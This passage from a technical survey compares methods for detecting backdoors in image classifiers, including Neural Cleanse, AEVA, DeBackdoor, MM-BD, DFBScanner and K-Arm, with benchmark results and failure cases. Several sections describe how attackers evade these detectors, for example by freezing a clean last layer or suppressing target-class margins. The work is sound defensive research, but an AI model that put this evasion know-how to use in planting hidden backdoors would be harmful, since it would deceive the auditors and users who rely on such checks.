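A trigger that works on only one source class causes a different problem. Neural Cleanse looks for a mask that works on images of all classes, so the mask it finds may be larger than the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues suggested searching every pair of source and target class, which worked in a single test on handwritten digits. This search multiplies the computation by roughly the number of classes.

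Searching every class is slow. One class of the 1,283-face model took 14.6 seconds on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, and the whole model took 5.2 hours. The larger face models took up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of the masks settles early, so they stopped all the searches after about ten iterations and finished only the 100 most suspicious classes, plus 100 random ones to estimate the usual spread. This cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3. K-Arm, a later method, decides as it goes which class to search next. Models that locate objects in pictures have far more combinations to search. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners averaged 50 hours per model in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes.

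Finally, a mask and a pattern cannot compactly describe a filter, or a warp, which moves pixels by amounts that depend on the picture. Reese and colleagues describe two methods that widen the search. FeatureRE looks for the backdoor in the network's internal representation of the image as well as in the pixels. UNICORN also learns to transform the image so that a trigger spread over the pixels can become a compact patch. Attackers can also evade gradient-based searches. GRASP, an attack designed by another TrojAI team, does this by altering how quickly the network's output changes around images with the trigger.

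### AEVA: working from labels alone

Gradient descent requires the classifier's weights. An auditor who can only send pictures to an online service and read the class it returns has to estimate the gradient by changing a picture slightly and checking whether the class changes. This works only when the picture is close enough to the boundary between two classes for a slight change to alter the result, and pictures stamped with a half-finished trigger are rarely that close.

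Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, found a way round this by solving an easier problem. Stamping a trigger on a picture x gives x + μ − m · x, where μ = m · Δ. Since pixel values are at most 1, leaving out the last term changes the loss by at most C|m|, where C limits how steeply the loss can change with any pixel. When the mask is small, the auditor can therefore drop it and search for a perturbation μ to add to the picture, with the loss

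ℓ(y, f(x + μ)) + λ|μ|

AEVA does this separately for each picture. It blends the picture with one from the candidate class until the result lies on the boundary between that class and the rest. Then it tests 200 copies of the blend, each with different slight random noise, and records +1 if the model returns the candidate class and −1 if it doesn't. It estimates the gradient by multiplying each noise pattern by its result and averaging the products.

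Most clean networks can also be fooled by small perturbations, so the size of μ is weak evidence of a backdoor. AEVA uses its shape instead. If the candidate class has a backdoor, the perturbation tends to concentrate on the few pixels where the trigger would be, forming a sharp peak. Guo and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model as the number of poisoned examples grows without limit, but the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

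The peak doesn't appear in every picture. In a test on one backdoored network, 47% of the peaks for the target class were no higher than those for innocent classes. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak from several pictures. If the pictures are independent, the chance that all the peaks from six of them fall in the innocent range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. AEVA then adds up the highest peaks over all source classes and applies the MAD test to the totals, this time looking for an unusually large one. Guo and colleagues set the threshold at 4 after trying the method on a separate set of models.

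AEVA was tested on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three image collections. A backdoored model counted as correct only if AEVA flagged the target class and no other. AEVA got 91.7% of the backdoored models and 95.4% of the clean ones right on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 96.7% and 99.2% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Depending on the attack, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for Neural Cleanse, and on TinyImageNet it did slightly better than Neural Cleanse. AEVA therefore lost little accuracy on these models by working without the weights. One of the four attacks was a clean-label attack, and AEVA caught at least 93% of those models in each collection.

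AEVA keeps the outlier test, so it still needs most classes to be free of backdoors. On CIFAR-10 it became unreliable at about three target classes. A large trigger also spreads out the perturbation and flattens the peak, so AEVA failed on TinyImageNet once triggers reached about 14 by 14 pixels, or 5% of the picture. Several triggers for the same class have a similar effect. With three triggers, detection accuracy fell to 48.3%, but summing the five highest values instead of using only the highest raised it to 88.3%. An attacker who knows which version the auditor uses could presumably add more triggers, though on TinyImageNet four or more noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on clean images.

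### DeBackdoor: searching a described space

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) flags a model if it can find any trigger that works more than 95% of the time, because a backdoor is useful only if its trigger has a high attack success rate. It does not compare classes, so a class counts as suspect whether or not the others look the same. The auditor needs a few clean images and the model's class probabilities, which is more than AEVA requires, but does not need the weights.

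The auditor has to define a template in advance for each kind of trigger to look for. For a patch, the search covers its position, size, shape and pattern. For a warp, it covers the settings of the grid that distorts the picture. Other templates cover faint noise and patterns blended into the whole image. A search over pixels fails on warps because the same grid settings change every picture differently. Searching over the settings avoids this problem.

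The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search, since a slightly better trigger usually flips no additional image. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version,

cASR = average over the images of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and λ (unrelated to the price per pixel in Neural Cleanse) sets how sharply the score rises around δ = 0. Suppose λ is 10, and a stamped image gets 0.30 for the target class and 0.50 for its true class. It contributes 0.12. If a change to the trigger moves these probabilities to 0.38 and 0.45, the contribution rises to 0.33, although the model's answer is still the true class. The search can tell that the change helped.

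DeBackdoor uses simulated annealing to find good triggers without gradients. It starts with a random trigger, makes a random change, such as moving the patch or recolouring a pixel, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on it also keeps many changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger that no single change can improve. It keeps fewer of these as the search goes on. Popovic and colleagues point out that simulated annealing finds the best solution if it runs long enough, but this doesn't guarantee success in the 10,000 steps they used. At 32 images per step, the search sends at least 320,000 images to the model for each class, which may be expensive or conspicuous if the model is a paid online service.

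Popovic and colleagues tested the method on the 2,000 models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, and it beat all 39 entries as well as Neural Cleanse and AEVA. Its AUC was 1.0 for every combination of trigger type and dataset except patches on handwritten digits, where it was 0.9. Some of those patches covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, large enough to turn one digit into another.

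They also compared detectors on a separate set of models, taking most of the figures for older methods from an earlier paper. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method caught while flagging at most 5% of clean models. ImageNet-R here means 20 classes of larger photographs.

| Models | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch, all source classes | 90% | 100% |
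| CIFAR-10 | Patch, one source class | 7% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Filter, all source classes | 13% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Patch, all source classes | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Patch, one source class | 21% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Filter, all source classes | 51% | 96% |
| ImageNet-R | Patch, all source classes | 75% | 100% |
| ImageNet-R | Patch, one source class | 0% | 100% |
| ImageNet-R | Filter, all source classes | 23% | 100% |

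Neural Cleanse did well on the attacks it was designed for and missed most of the others. DeBackdoor's advantage is less certain, because its designers knew which kinds of trigger the models contained and gave it matching templates. An independent retest would be stronger evidence.

The fixed threshold of 95% can also fail when the template only roughly fits the trigger. DeBackdoor has no template for LIRA, an attack that generates faint noise for each picture, so it searched for a single noise pattern that works on all pictures. On CIFAR-10, the best patterns scored 75% on average for backdoored models and 16% for clean ones. The scores separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.0), but an auditor who applied the 95% threshold would miss many of the backdoored models. Popovic and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold in such cases. However, the auditor needs scores from comparable clean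 models to decide how far to lower it, and DeBackdoor was meant to work without them.

The auditor must also limit the size of the trigger. If the limit is too large, DeBackdoor finds patches that work on clean models too, because a patch over half the picture can show another object. If the limit is too small, the search misses larger triggers. The same trade-off applies to newer detectors. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which also searches class by class, looks only for perturbations that change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, so its search does not cover visible stickers.

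Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which detects the kinds of attack in its database. DeBackdoor did catch two attacks it had no template for, because they behaved enough like patches. But when it finds nothing, the auditor can conclude only that the model probably has no trigger of the types and sizes searched. DeBackdoor also still searches each class separately. At about a minute per class for patches on CIFAR-10 models, a similar model with 1,000 classes would take about 18 hours on one graphics card, and searching every pair of source and target class would take about two years.

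## Expected transferability and maximum margin: tests that name the target class

Neural Cleanse flags a class whose mask is much smaller than the median. This comparison fails when a model has only two classes or many target classes. Zhen Xiang, David Miller, George Kesidis and colleagues developed a series of detectors that use other tests. Each detector examines a single model without reference models and identifies the class the attacker probably targeted.

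### Searching every pair of classes

The 2019 detector of Xiang and colleagues relies on a difference between clean and backdoored networks. A tiny perturbation can make a clean network classify one picture of a car as a truck, but a single perturbation that does this to most pictures of cars has to be much larger. If an attacker has trained the network to classify cars with a faint pattern as trucks, the pattern itself is a small perturbation that works on most cars.

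For every source class s and target class t, the detector therefore looks for a small perturbation v that satisfies

(share of class-s pictures x for which the network classifies x + v as t) ≥ 80%

Like DeBackdoor, the program replaces this share with a smoother measure, in this case the average score for class t. It raises this score by gradient ascent, starting from v = 0 and stopping once 80% of the pictures have flipped. Because v starts at zero, it is usually still small when the search stops, so the search doesn't need a per-pixel penalty like the one in Neural Cleanse.

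The auditor needs the weights and some clean pictures of every class. The method assumes that the trigger is a faint perturbation and that the attacker chose only one target class, but it assumes nothing about the trigger's shape or position. For triggers that are visible objects, such as a tennis ball, Xiang and colleagues designed a companion search that measures what share of the source pictures a reconstructed pattern can switch to the target class.

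A model with ten classes has 90 pairs, and the detector must decide whether the smallest of the 90 perturbations is suspiciously small. It takes the reciprocal of each perturbation's size, so that small perturbations give large values. One target class can account for at most nine pairs, so the detector sets aside the nine largest values and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the other 81. The fit allows for the missing large values, since some of them may come from clean pairs. Let G(r) be the chance that a clean pair has a value below r. The chance that the largest of 90 clean values would reach the observed maximum is then

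p = 1 − G(r_max)⁹⁰

If p is below 0.05, the detector flags the model and names the pair with the largest value as the source and target class. The exponent corrects for the number of pairs, so a value that one clean pair in 1,000 would reach gives p = 0.086, and the model passes. A value that one clean pair in 10,000 would reach gives p = 0.009, and the detector flags the model.

Two classes that look alike can cause a false alarm. If a network already mistakes many cars for trucks, a small perturbation is enough to raise that share to 80%. Xiang and colleagues offer an optional correction, which estimates how large a perturbation would have caused the existing errors and adds that to the measured size.

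The detector was tested on four groups of 25 models trained on CIFAR-10. With one source class, it found the right pair in 23 of the models with a four-pixel trigger and 23 of those with a faint chessboard pattern. With nine source classes, it found the right pair in all 25 models with the chessboard. It flagged no clean models. Neural Cleanse found the target class in 9, 4 and 25 models in these three backdoored groups, respectively, and falsely flagged 4 clean ones. For the chessboard with one source class, the Wilson intervals for the detection rate are 75 to 98% for the pair search and 6 to 35% for Neural Cleanse, so the advantage is clear. However, cars were the source class in all the attacks with one source class, so these tests are weaker evidence about other classes.

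The detector identifies the target class more reliably than the source class. In the chessboard group with one source class, it identified the correct target every time, even when it got the source wrong. The trigger also worked on the wrongly identified source classes, flipping the classification of more than 88% of their pictures.

### Does a change that flips one picture flip others?

The pair search has only two values to compare in a two-class model, such as one that separates diseased from healthy scans. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* replaces perturbation size with expected transferability (ET).

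Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs, and an auditor wants to know whether "dog" is a target class. The auditor takes a picture of a cat, x, and finds the smallest perturbation that makes the network classify it as a dog. The auditor then adds the same perturbation to another picture of a cat, y. If the network also classifies the perturbed y as a dog, the perturbation transfers from x to y. Expected transferability (ET) is the probability that this happens for two randomly chosen cat pictures.

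The smallest perturbation that makes a clean network misclassify a picture of a cat usually exploits details of that picture and rarely transfers to others. If the network is backdoored, the perturbation often resembles the trigger and so works on other pictures of cats too.

The threshold follows from counting pairs. For two random cats, let B be the chance that both perturbations transfer and N the chance that neither does. At least one transfers with probability 1 − N. Adding the chance of transfer from x to y to the chance of transfer from y to x counts the cases where both transfer twice, so

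P(x → y) + P(y → x) = (1 − N) + B

Since x and y are drawn in the same way, each chance on the left equals ET. Therefore

ET = ½ + ½(B − N)

Expected transferability (ET) is above one half exactly when the share of pairs in which both perturbations transfer (B) is larger than the share in which neither does (N). If B is 5% and N is 80%, ET is 0.125. If the percentages are swapped, ET is 0.875.

The formula holds for any classifier, but for clean classes to stay below one half, N must also be at least as large as B in clean networks. The researchers checked this with 50 pairs of pictures in each of six clean networks. For most pairs, the smallest perturbation that flipped both pictures was larger than the smallest one that flipped either picture alone. They also proved, for a simplified two-class problem, that ET cannot exceed one half without a backdoor.

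For backdoored classes, the argument depends on the search being slightly imprecise. Suppose the smallest perturbation for each cat picture is a weakened copy of the trigger, just strong enough to flip that picture. In any pair, the copy for the harder picture to flip also works on the easier one, but not the reverse, so ET is one half, exactly the threshold. Real searches usually overshoot the minimum, so the definition also accepts perturbations that exceed it by up to a small amount ε. When two pictures are about equally hard to flip, each one's copy can then work on the other, which raises ET above one half. If the whole trigger is no larger than ε and works on every picture, ET is 1.

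To estimate ET, the auditor needs about 20 clean pictures per class. For each picture, the program repeats the search from random starting points and lists which of the other 19 pictures the resulting perturbations flip. It stops when four searches in a row add nothing to the list. A picture whose perturbations flip 17 of the other 19 contributes 17/19, and ET is the average over all 20 pictures. The auditor can use the search from 2019 for faint perturbations or the Neural Cleanse search for patches.

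Because the threshold is always one half, the auditor can judge each class without comparing it with the others, and can find that both classes of a two-class model are targets. A fixed threshold on mask size would not allow such separate judgments, because masks are generally larger for 96×96-pixel images than for 32×32-pixel images, with or without a backdoor.

In tests on two-class models made from six image datasets, the detector found every target class in 136 of 145 models with faint triggers and in 103 of 105 with patch triggers. Among 145 clean models, the search for faint triggers raised no false alarms and the search for patches raised 14. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger type would run both searches and so falsely flag about 10% of clean models like these.

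With more than two classes, the detector pools the images of all classes except the suspected target into one class. In nine models with one, two or three attacks each, the highest ET of any class was between 0.65 and 0.99, and in three clean models it was at most 0.27. But pooling could hide a trigger that works on only one source class. In a ten-class model, that class supplies about a ninth of the pooled images, so a perturbation resembling the trigger may flip too few of them to raise ET above one half.

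### MM-BD: how far one class can get ahead

All these searches have to assume something about how the trigger alters a picture. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid this by looking for the input, of any kind, on which a class wins by the largest margin. For class c, the statistic is

r_c = the maximum over all inputs x of [g_c(x) − the largest g_k(x) among the other classes k]

where g_c(x) is the logit for class c. The program starts with pictures of random noise and changes the pixels by gradient ascent, keeping them within the valid range of colours. It does this 30 times per class and keeps the largest margin. The result need not look like anything, so the auditor doesn't need clean pictures.

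A backdoor tends to raise the target class's margin because the trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the true class. Suppose a plain stop sign has a logit of 4 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", so "stop" leads by 3. For "speed limit" to lead by 3 when a yellow square is added to the sign, the square must shift the difference by 6. In a simple linear model, where the contributions of sign and square add up, the square alone puts "speed limit" 6 ahead of "stop". Real networks are not linear, and this argument does not limit how large the margins of other classes can be. Wang and colleagues also attribute the larger margin to the network overfitting to the trigger, which is nearly the same in every poisoned picture, while natural features vary.

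To test whether the largest margin is an outlier, MM-BD fits a Gamma distribution H to the margins of the other K − 1 classes and computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

The maximum-margin test flags the model if p is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest margin as the target. A ten-class model would not be flagged if its largest margin were at the 99th percentile of the fitted distribution (p = 0.086), but it would be at the 99.5th (p = 0.044). In a two-class model, only one margin is left to fit the distribution to, so the test cannot replace expected transferability.

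Wang and colleagues compared MM-BD with older detectors on 30 CIFAR-10 models of each kind. The table shows the share of models that each method classified correctly. A backdoored model counts as correct only if the method also identified the target class.

| Models | Source classes | Neural Cleanse | Pair search | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 57% | 77% | 87% |
| Faint chessboard | One | 67% | 100% | 87% |
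| Faint chessboard | Nine | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Single pixel | One | 57% | 93% | 83% |
| Single pixel | Nine | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets patch | One | 93% | 23% | 90% |
| BadNets patch | Nine | 97% | 13% | 100% |
| One-colour patch | One | 90% | 17% | 77% |
| One-colour patch | Nine | 77% | 23% | 100% |
| Blended patch | One | 37% | 47% | 87% |
| Blended patch | Nine | 33% | 63% | 100% |

The older methods did best on the triggers they were designed for, while MM-BD did reasonably well on all the triggers tested. MM-BD was also faster, taking 27 seconds per model compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, MM-BD took a little over eight minutes and Neural Cleanse took about three hours.

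MM-BD also detected all ten models in which the trigger was a warp, and eight of ten in which the trigger varied from image to image. It detected clean-label attacks more reliably when they succeeded more often, flagging ten of ten models at an attack success rate of 94%, six of ten at 65% and one of ten at 11%.

A threshold of 0.05 should flag 5% of clean models, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 11.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to estimating the distribution from only nine margins. A stricter threshold of 0.005 flagged no clean models and caught 82.3% of the backdoored ones, down from 91.3% at 0.05.

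A clean model can also have an unusually large margin for one class if that class had far more training pictures than the rest or, as *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* points out, has very distinctive natural features. Conversely, a backdoored model can go undetected if every class is a target, because all the margins are then large and none stands out. They would still look large next to those of clean models, but MM-BD was meant to work without clean models.

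An attacker who controls the training can also train the network to keep the target class's margin small and the others large. One such model had an attack success rate of 96% and passed the test with p = 0.34. A single pass through the training data took nearly 11 hours with this method, while ordinary training took 35 minutes in total.

### Sixty per cent in the Rayan contest

MM-BD did much worse on models that other people had made. In the Rayan AI Contest, run by Sharif University of Technology, one task was to tell clean image classifiers from backdoored ones. The organisers used several datasets and kinds of attack, including clean-label attacks and triggers that differ between images. They kept the test models private and allowed one minute per model. Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025), in *No Trust Issues Here*, report that MM-BD classified about 60% of the models correctly.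 On a collection with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, guessing would get 50% right, and the rates Wang and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 would give 90%.

Nafisi and colleagues kept the idea of looking for one class with an extreme response, but changed how the search and the test work:

- They began with real pictures, enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels, instead of random noise.
- They optimised the values computed by an early layer of the network instead of the pixels. After trying every layer, they chose the one that best exposed backdoors.
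- They replaced the Gamma distribution with an exponential one, which separated clean and backdoored models best among the distributions they tried, and raised the threshold for p from 0.05 to 0.08.

These changes brought the accuracy to 78%. The team won the contest overall but came second in this task, one percentage point behind the winner. They report only the combined gain, so it is unclear which change helped most. The new version needs clean pictures, which MM-BD did not. They also chose the layer for a single architecture, PreActResNet18, so it may not be the best layer in other networks.

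### DFBScanner: reading only the last layer

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, published a much faster detector in May 2026. DFBScanner uses weight analysis and examines only the network's last layer, which computes the logit for class i as

z_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

Here f(x) is the previous layer's output, and w_i and b_i are the weights and bias for class i. Each time the network trains on a poisoned picture, gradient descent adds a multiple of that picture's f(x) to the target class's weights and raises that class's bias. Over many steps, this can make the target class's parameters look different from those of the other classes.

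In some networks the difference is a higher average weight for the target class, while in others it is a larger bias or only a change in the spread of the class's weights. DFBScanner therefore has 62 indicators to choose from, including the average, variance and length of each class's weights, and the angle between them and the weights of other classes. It averages a selection of these into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. If the two lists differ too much, it flags the model and names the class with the highest score as the target.

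DFBScanner detected 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones, across four datasets, 12 architectures and 10 kinds of attack. On a larger collection that included these models, with 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean, the rates were 97.22% and 4.19%. DFBScanner therefore flagged 2 of the 210 clean models in the smaller collection but 14 of the 172 others, or 8%, so the 0.95% false positive rate is probably too optimistic. At a false positive rate of 4.19%, only about a fifth of the flags would be correct if one model in a hundred were backdoored.

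Yu and colleagues also ran MM-BD on the smaller collection, after adjusting its threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. It detected 38.67% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 21.43% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy would be 59%, close to the 60% in the Rayan contest. Yu and colleagues developed a rival method, so they have an interest in MM-BD scoring poorly, but another team working on a different collection reached nearly the same figure. Yu and colleagues point out that the original tests of MM-BD covered only a few architectures.

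DFBScanner takes about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, while MM-BD averaged 456 seconds with a graphics card. At that speed, a website that hosts thousands of models could use DFBScanner to check every upload. That time excludes choosing the indicators and thresholds, for which Yu and colleagues used another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models with the same datasets, architectures and kinds of attack. An auditor who receives a single unfamiliar model does not have such a collection.

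An auditor with a batch of similar models can look for those whose scores differ from the rest, but this works only if most of the batch is clean. In one test of this method, Yu and colleagues hid one backdoored model among the clean ones for each combination of architecture and dataset. They found all 18 backdoored models and falsely flagged one of the 382 clean models.

An attacker can evade DFBScanner by training a clean network, freezing its last layer and then training the other layers on poisoned data. The last layer then contains no trace of the attack. DFBScanner detected only 11.7% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. This method lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2 to 3 percentage points and the attack success rate by 8 to 9 points.

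## K-Arm: searching the likely target classes first

DFBScanner is fast because it never searches for a trigger, but an attacker can evade it by keeping the last layer clean. Trigger inversion examines the whole network, and it takes longer as the number of classes grows. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a TrojAI model with 23 classes in 15 hours. Neural Cleanse spends most of that time on classes that the attacker did not target.

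Neural Cleanse's shortcut of finishing only the most promising searches can miss the target class. Shen and colleagues found that in a Round 2 model with 14 classes, the target class still had a larger mask than most other classes after ten steps, so a rule that kept only the five most promising classes dropped it. With the shortcut, Neural Cleanse correctly classified an average of only 58% of the published models from the first four rounds. Shen and colleagues' method, K-Arm, repeatedly updates its choice of which class to search as results come in.

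### Deciding where to search next

K-Arm is named after the K-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler faces K slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which arm to pull next. In K-Arm, each arm is a search for one trigger that sends images to a given target class, either from every other class or from a single source class. A model with N classes has N arms of the first kind and N(N − 1) of the second, for a total of N², which is 529 for 23 classes.

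Pre-screening discards most of these arms before any search begins. If an attacker adds a yellow square to stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs, the network learns to link both the square and some ordinary features of stop signs with "speed limit". The speed-limit logit therefore tends to be rather high even on clean stop signs. K-Arm runs clean images through the network and keeps a target class if its logit is among the top 25% of logits for at least 65% of the images. For a single source class, the target's logit must meet this criterion on at least 90% of that class's images. On models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, pre-screening left about 20 target classes to search.

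Each remaining arm then gets two rounds of optimisation. A round uses the same kind of mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse. It ends when the program finds a smaller mask that still flips more than 99% of the images, or when it has failed to do so after ten passes through them. After this warm-up, K-Arm gives out further rounds one at a time. With a probability of 30% it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest value of

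A = (|M₁| − |M|) / t + β/|M|

Here |M₁| is the size of the first mask that worked, |M| is the size of the current one, t is the time spent on that arm so far, and β is 100,000. The first term is the average speed at which the mask has shrunk, and the second favours masks that are already small. (The published formula has the first difference the other way round, but the accompanying text makes clear that faster shrinking should raise the value.)

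Suppose the mask for one class has shrunk from 1,000 to 800 in 20 seconds. Its value is 10 + 125 = 135. The mask for another class has shrunk from 4,000 to 1,000 in the same time, so its value is 150 + 100 = 250. K-Arm continues with the second class, although its mask is still larger. Searches on clean classes tend to get stuck, and the first term of their value then falls as time passes. The random picks let K-Arm return to a class that started badly. K-Arm stops when it finds a small enough mask or runs out of time. It flags the model if the smallest mask is below a fixed threshold, which was 300 for TrojAI models.

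Shen and colleagues tracked the searches on 100 poisoned models from each of the four rounds. The target class had the smallest mask in only 60 to 70% of the models after the warm-up, but in about 90% by the end.

A small mask can also appear without a backdoor if two classes look alike. In one clean Round 4 model, K-Arm found a small pattern that made the model classify signs of one class as another, and the pattern resembled the symbol on the second sign. When two classes are this similar, a small change usually works in the opposite direction too, whereas a planted trigger normally works in only one. K-Arm therefore runs a symmetry check on pairs of classes, searching in both directions and dividing the value of A for one direction by the value for the other. A high ratio points to a backdoor.

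### Time and accuracy on TrojAI models

Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on 3,231 published TrojAI models, leaving out those with filter triggers. The table shows the share of models classified correctly and the average time per model.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse with its shortcut | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
| K-Arm, bandit rule only | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
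| K-Arm with pre-screening | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

Pre-screening cut the average time by 92%, from 1,773 to 138 seconds, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding the symmetry check doubled the time but raised accuracy by 11 points. Without its shortcut, Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds per model. Reese and colleagues put K-Arm's saving at 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a method that starts its search from suspicious neurons. Shen and colleagues also report that K-Arm without the symmetry check was 10.8, 8.6 and 4.8 times as fast as the fastest rival in these three rounds. The more accurate version, with the check, was 4.5, 4.9 and 2.6 times as fast.

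Pre-screening did not improve accuracy, even though a detector that examines fewer classes has fewer chances of a false alarm. This may be because the classes that pre-screening keeps are those the network already partly confuses with others, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

On TrojAI's secret test models, which included filter triggers, K-Arm came first or second in each of the four rounds, with an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 and a cross-entropy between 0.29 and 0.35. On seven ImageNet models with backdoors and seven without, the version with pre-screening classified all 14 correctly in under four minutes each, while Neural Cleanse took 61 hours per model and classified 71% correctly. A perfect score on 14 models is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 78%.

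K-Arm did worse on models from another source. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival detector, tested K-Arm on its own collection of models. Half were clean, and the rest had been backdoored with eight kinds of attack, including warps and colour changes. K-Arm classified 65% of the models correctly when the attack had one target class, and 54% when each source class had its own target. The full method might have done better, because the paper's accuracy figures for K-Arm on TrojAI's Rounds 2 to 4 are identical to those of the version without the symmetry check.

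An attacker who knows about pre-screening can train the network to keep the target class's logit low on clean images. When Shen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 models, a moderate penalty on the logit reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, and a stronger one reduced it to 40%. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80.0% to 71.4% and then to 65.5%, which a customer would probably notice.

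### Hints from outside the model

K-Arm uses the model it is auditing to identify likely target classes. *Isolate Trigger* does the same, with a quick step that picks out suspicious classes and a slow step that examines only those. On face images, the quick step took 0.53 seconds per sample and the slow one 541 seconds.

An auditor can also get a hint before inspecting the model by asking which errors would benefit an attacker. Zhang and Evans (2018) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* that only some misclassifications benefit an attacker, and that classifying a malicious program as harmless does more damage than the reverse. They record these judgements in a cost matrix, which has an entry for every pair of source and target class. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of matrix in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*,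 with a zero for any error that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause. Both groups use the matrix to train classifiers that resist small perturbations, but an auditor could use it to decide which pairs to search first.

Sometimes an auditor can guess the target class from the task. In several of TrojAI's malware rounds, Reese and colleagues explain, the testers put triggers into harmless PDF files, Android apps or network traffic and left the labels correct, so that malware carrying the trigger would be classified as harmless. Most auditors would have guessed that target. Another round used classifiers that identify which packer, a tool that compresses or disguises a program, was used on a piece of malware. The target in that round was a packer called UPX, which an attacker would have no obvious motive to choose.

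Nobody knows how often such guesses would identify a real attacker's target. Zhang and Evans concede that handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, two of the most common test datasets, offer no obvious way to rank misclassifications by the harm they would do in a real security problem. Researchers who plant backdoors in models trained on these datasets often choose the target arbitrarily, so a hint that works on their models may only reflect how they choose targets.

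An attacker who has to get false labels past a check may also prefer certain pairs of classes. Dey and Islam proposed a way to find these pairs in advance in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026). They studied FLIP, an attack that changes training labels but not images. When FLIP changed 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the trained network classified 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer.

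One way to catch false labels before training is to compare each image with similar ones. Dey and Islam used DINOv2, a public image network that has never seen the labels, to find the 20 nearest neighbours of each image. If someone relabelled a picture of a truck as a deer, its suspicion score would be

1 − (share of its 20 nearest neighbours labelled "deer")

The "stealthy-flip pool" for truck→deer is the number of truck pictures whose score would be at most 0.5, meaning that at least half of their neighbours are deer. An attacker could relabel these pictures as deer without making them look out of place. The calculation requires clean labels but no attack or training, and takes seconds once DINOv2 has processed the images.

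The pool was empty for 29 of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs of classes. Dey and Islam attacked four pairs. They then used a related check, which compares each image with the average of every class, to find images that looked mislabelled. They deleted those images and retrained the network.

| Pair | Pool | Attack success rate without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck→deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
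| car→truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| cat→dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| dog→cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The check removed the backdoor only for the pair with an empty pool. That is one pair out of 29, so the result may not hold for the others. Among the three remaining pairs, pool size did not affect how much of the attack survived.

The truck→deer attack worked almost perfectly when nobody checked the labels, so an empty pool makes a pair a less likely target only if someone checked them before training. An auditor who receives a finished model rarely knows whether this happened. If the auditor knows that it did, they could leave 29 of the 90 pairs until last, provided the attacker used false labels. A clean-label attack would pass the label check whichever pair it targeted.

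### When a hint beats a full search

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector tests each class separately and each test has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on a clean class. The chance of at least one false alarm in a clean model is then 1 − 0.99^k for k classes, which is 63% for 100 classes and 3% for three.

An auditor who tests only three hinted classes avoids most false alarms but misses the backdoor if its target is any other class. This limited search finds the target with probability h × power, where h is the chance that the hint includes the target class and power is the chance that the detector flags the target class when it tests it. If the hint includes the target 60% of the time, even a perfect detector finds at most 60% of the targets.

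A fair comparison gives both searches the same overall false alarm rate. Detectors that examine many classes often correct for the number already. The maximum-margin test does so with its exponent, and *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, uses the same formula. If the overall rate is to be α, each of k independent tests may have a false alarm rate of

1 − (1 − α)^(1/k)

For α = 5%, this is 0.051% per class with 100 classes and 1.7% with three. The limited search can use a much more lenient threshold, so it has more power on the classes it does test. Call its power p₃ and that of the full search p₁₀₀. The limited search finds more targets if h × p₃ is greater than p₁₀₀, or

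h > p₁₀₀ / p₃

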